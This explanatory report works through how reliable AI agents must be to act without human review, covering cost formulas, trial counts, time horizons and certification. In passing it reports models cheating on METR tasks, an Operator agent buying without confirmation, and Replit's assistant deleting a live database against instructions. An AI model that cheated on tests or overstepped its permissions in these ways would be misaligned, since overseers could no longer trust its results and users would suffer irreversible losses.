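Memory did little harm on tasks that Mistral could already solve. Of the 13 it solved at least once without memory, it still solved 10 with corrections and 11 with verdicts, losses that chance could explain. The feedback in the study was always correct, but in real use a customer may accept a wrong refund without complaint. The agent could then store the mistake as a rule and repeat it for everyone who asks.

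## How reliable an agent must be to act without human review

A person who checks an agent's actions can stop a wrong refund before it reaches a customer, but checking takes time and people miss mistakes. The success rate an agent needs to act without review depends on how much harm a failure would do and how much review would help.

### Weighing failures against review

Let f be the chance that an action is wrong, C the cost of a wrong action that takes effect, r the cost of reviewing one action, and m the share of wrong actions that the reviewer misses. The average cost per action is then

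without review: f × C

with review: r + m × f × C

Acting without review is cheaper when f is below

r / ((1 − m) × C)

The table applies this, using invented costs, to an agent that is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer who misses one error in five. In one task, the agent sorts a customer's email, and a colleague can quickly move it if it lands in the wrong folder. In the other, the agent pays a supplier $20,000, and the company can't recover money sent to the wrong account.

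| | Sorting an email | Paying a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failure (C) | $2 | $20,000 |
| Cost of review (r) | $0.50 | $10 |
| Average cost without review | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Average cost with review | $0.52 | $210 |
| Failure rate above which review pays | 31% | 0.0625%, or 1 in 1,600 |

The same agent should sort emails without human review but never make payments without it. The thresholds for the two tasks differ by a factor of 500. Even with review, errors would cost the company an average of $200 per payment, so it may do better to have an employee make the payments.

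Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. This is true for an agent that makes payments, but a 10% failure rate is well within the acceptable range for one that sorts emails.

If reviewers miss half of the wrong payments, the threshold rises from 0.0625% to 0.1% because review is less useful, even though the agent is no safer. Reviewers may also pay less attention as an agent improves, because nearly everything they see is correct. In the CASEL simulation, Zhang and colleagues assume that human approval removes 96% of errors, a figure they did not measure.

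The failure rate in the formula has to be the rate for that kind of request, not the agent's average over all requests.

### How many trials a claim needs

An agent that never failed in testing may still fail in use. If an agent fails at a rate f and the trials are independent, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Once that chance is under 5%, a tester who has seen no failures in n trials can claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below f. For a rate of 1%, this takes 299 trials without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

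| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 31% (sorting emails) | 8 |
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.0625% (paying suppliers) | 4,792 |

Many agent benchmarks run each task only once, and those that repeat tasks usually run three to eight trials of each. Eight successes in eight trials are just enough to justify letting an agent sort emails without human review. Three successes in three trials rule out only failure rates above 63%, at 95% confidence.

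Combining results across tasks can support a claim about an agent's average failure rate. An agent that succeeded on all four trials of each of τ-Banking's 97 tasks would have 388 successes, enough to claim an average failure rate below 1% on those tasks. It could still be unreliable on one of them, since an agent that fails a task half the time has a one-in-16 chance of succeeding in all four trials. The results also support only a weaker claim about bank requests in general. If every trial of a task ends the same way, the 388 trials contain only 97 independent results, enough to claim a failure rate below about 3%.

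A good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, and even at 0.1% the chance is 74%. A tester can plan in advance to allow one failure, but supporting the 1% claim then takes 473 trials.

The amount of testing needed also depends on the statistical method. Zhang and colleagues tested a procedure that certifies an upper limit on the average harm from an agent's unchecked actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 40,000 simulated records, it could not certify any limit below 0.014, although the true average was under 0.005. The procedure relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that is very loose for rare events. Alone, it would require about 15,000 trials without a failure to support the 1% claim, instead of 299.

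Older industries set much stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also say that SIL 4, the highest level in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. For safety systems that rarely have to act, however, the standard itself gives a SIL 4 range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

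With testing alone, it would take about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, and about 340,000 years of flying to show that a system meets the aviation target. Engineers in these fields also rely on analysis. Rabanser and colleagues mention deterministic flight software and models of thousands of ways in which a nuclear reactor could fail. Nobody can yet analyse a language model that thoroughly, so evidence about an agent's reliability comes mostly from trials. Developers can still put the most important limits, such as a maximum payment, into ordinary code that engineers can analyse.

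Test results also go out of date. Changing the model or prompt produces a different agent, and even an unchanged agent may do worse after a company alters its database. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals.

### Why longer tasks are harder to leave alone

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs an error completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, assuming errors are independent. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to get 99.99% of steps right. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of them would complete about 90% of 100-step tasks.

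Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured how success changes with task length. They ran ten open models three times on each of 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, grouped by how long each task would take a person. The table shows the average success rate of a single attempt, followed by partial-credit scores from 0 to 1 for each type of work.

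| Time a person needs | Single-attempt success | Software | Web research | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Scores on software tasks fell by half, while scores on document tasks hardly changed. This is partly because tasks that take a person the same amount of time can require different numbers of steps from an agent. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may require only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task that takes a person just as long.

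Khanal and colleagues define their "reliability decay curve" in terms of pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, but the curves they plot show pass@1, the success rate of single attempts. The difference matters for unreviewed work because an agent with a high pass@1 can still be inconsistent when it repeats a task. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 79.8% of attempts at the longest tasks, which is compatible with any pass^3 from 39% to 80%.

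They also conclude that success falls faster than a constant error rate per step would predict, but most of their results on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes don't support this. They assume that these tasks have about four times as many steps as the shortest ones, so at a constant error rate, a model's success rate should be the fourth power of its rate on short tasks. Qwen3 30B did worse than predicted, at 22% against 33%, but eight of the ten models did better. The claim fits the 5-to-30-minute tasks better, where about half of the models fell clearly short of the prediction.

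The advice to prefer models whose results vary more on long tasks than on short ones is mistaken. Results vary more as the success rate gets closer to 50%, so a model can score well on this measure by failing more often on long tasks. MiniMax M2.5 scored well because its success rate fell from 94% on the two shorter groups of tasks to 83% on the two longer ones.

One practical response is to keep tasks short. Rabanser and colleagues recount that Microsoft limited the length of Bing Chat conversations after the chatbot became erratic in long ones in 2023.

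### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses one figure, the time horizon, to summarise how long a task an agent can complete. According to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs an agent six times on each task, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the task's length, measured as the time a human expert needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

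Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
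| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. Models can also rank differently on the two measures. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the intervals overlap.

An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

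Few companies would leave costly work unreviewed at 80% success. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort it. Extending the fitted curve for Claude Mythos Preview would put its 99% horizon at about three minutes, but this is only a rough indication because the curve may have the wrong shape at such lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks.

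*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that errors in the human completion times could also shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the rate of growth would barely change. Cheating also affects them. According to Metavert, METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. An agent that cheats to pass an automatic test is especially risky to leave unreviewed, because the test records a success.

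METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Faisal (2026), citing a report by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

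Horizons for everyday work seem to be far shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of tasks that their agents complete 80% of the time. His ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that METR-style estimates for the same models would be 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' own figures. He derived the METR-style estimates indirectly, from general benchmark scores. He also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

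### Acting alone only when confident

With selective autonomy, an agent acts alone on requests it is likely to get right and sends the rest to a person. This works only if the agent's confidence distinguishes the requests it will get right from those it will get wrong.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests and gets 100 wrong, and human review is worthwhile whenever the failure rate is above 2%. If the agent is confident about 800 requests and gets only 8 of them (1%) wrong, it can handle those 800 alone, and people need to review only the other 200. If its confidence is unrelated to its success, the confident group also has a 10% failure rate, and people have to review everything.

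Rabanser and colleagues measure the calibration and discrimination of agents' confidence scores. Calibration is how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate. A perfectly calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, which is 50% if the scores are random. If an agent succeeded on 900 of 1,000 requests and reported 90% confidence on every one, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help anyone find the 100 failures.

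Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and the Claude models did particularly well on both of the study's benchmarks. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA's research questions, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Selective autonomy therefore looks more promising for structured customer service than for open-ended research, although the airline result comes from only 26 tasks.

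Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent for its confidence after it had finished. That is too late to stop an irreversible payment, unless the company holds the payment until the agent has answered. An agent that has to give its confidence before acting has less information and may judge less accurately.

An action's potential harm may be a better guide than its chance of error to whether an agent should take it without review. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, choosing unreviewed actions by potential harm led to 44% less harm on average than choosing them by estimated chance of error. Combining the two reduced harm by a further 10%. The size of the benefit depends on the mix of simulated actions, more than half of which only read information.

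A company also has to test the confident group separately. If the agent is confident about 80% of requests, getting 299 confident trials takes about 374 trials in total. The company should set the confidence cut-off before the test, because choosing one afterwards that happened to produce no failures would make the agent look safer than it is.

### What companies let agents do

Coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the output before using it, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The figure does not show whether anyone reviewed the other 12%.

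*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models), so a single review policy would suit neither kind of work. People at the company still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026).

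*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models, including two of the strongest available, on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Consumer products give agents more freedom. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). The user may be able to return an unwanted purchase, but can't reliably undo an email once someone has read it.

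Earlier incidents show how widely the harm from a failure can vary. Rabanser and colleagues recount that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, which was a dozen eggs for $31 according to the headline of the Washington Post article they cite. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it. Written instructions can't block an agent's actions, but a check on write actions or a database account without permission to delete could have stopped the deletion.

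Unreliability was the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite. The category covered both inaccurate answers and the burden of checking for them.

### For and against fixed certification thresholds

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from trial to real use, much as aircraft systems need certification. Princeton's summary of the findings goes further and recommends requiring reliability certification before deployment.

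A good reason for thresholds set by outsiders is that a company may not bear the full cost of its agent's mistakes. Suppose a wrongly refused refund costs the customer $300 and the company only $5 in complaint handling. If review costs $1 and catches 80% of errors, the company saves money by skipping review at any failure rate below 25%. Including the customer's loss lowers that threshold to about 0.4%. Customers can't run hundreds of trials to find out which threshold the company used. Fixing a threshold in advance also keeps a developer from lowering its standard after seeing disappointing results.

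Any single reliability threshold would be too strict for sorting emails or too lenient for large payments. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that companies could use a good score to justify deploying an agent too early. A certificate may also be a poor guide to an agent's reliability at a company whose customers and tools differ from those in the test.

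Some failures do more harm than others, which is a reason to set several thresholds rather than none. Aviation already does this, with explicit probabilities for different levels of risk. A regulator could likewise set a maximum failure rate for each class of harm, count the customer's losses as well as the company's, and specify how to test whether an agent meets it.

Frequent updates are harder to deal with, because a certificate for one version of an agent is weak evidence about the next. Repeating the tests is affordable for short tasks. Khanal and colleagues paid about half a cent per attempt, so 2,995 trials would cost about $15. For tasks that take a person a week, 2,995 trials would amount to nearly 60 years of human work, and a developer could not repeat them for every update.
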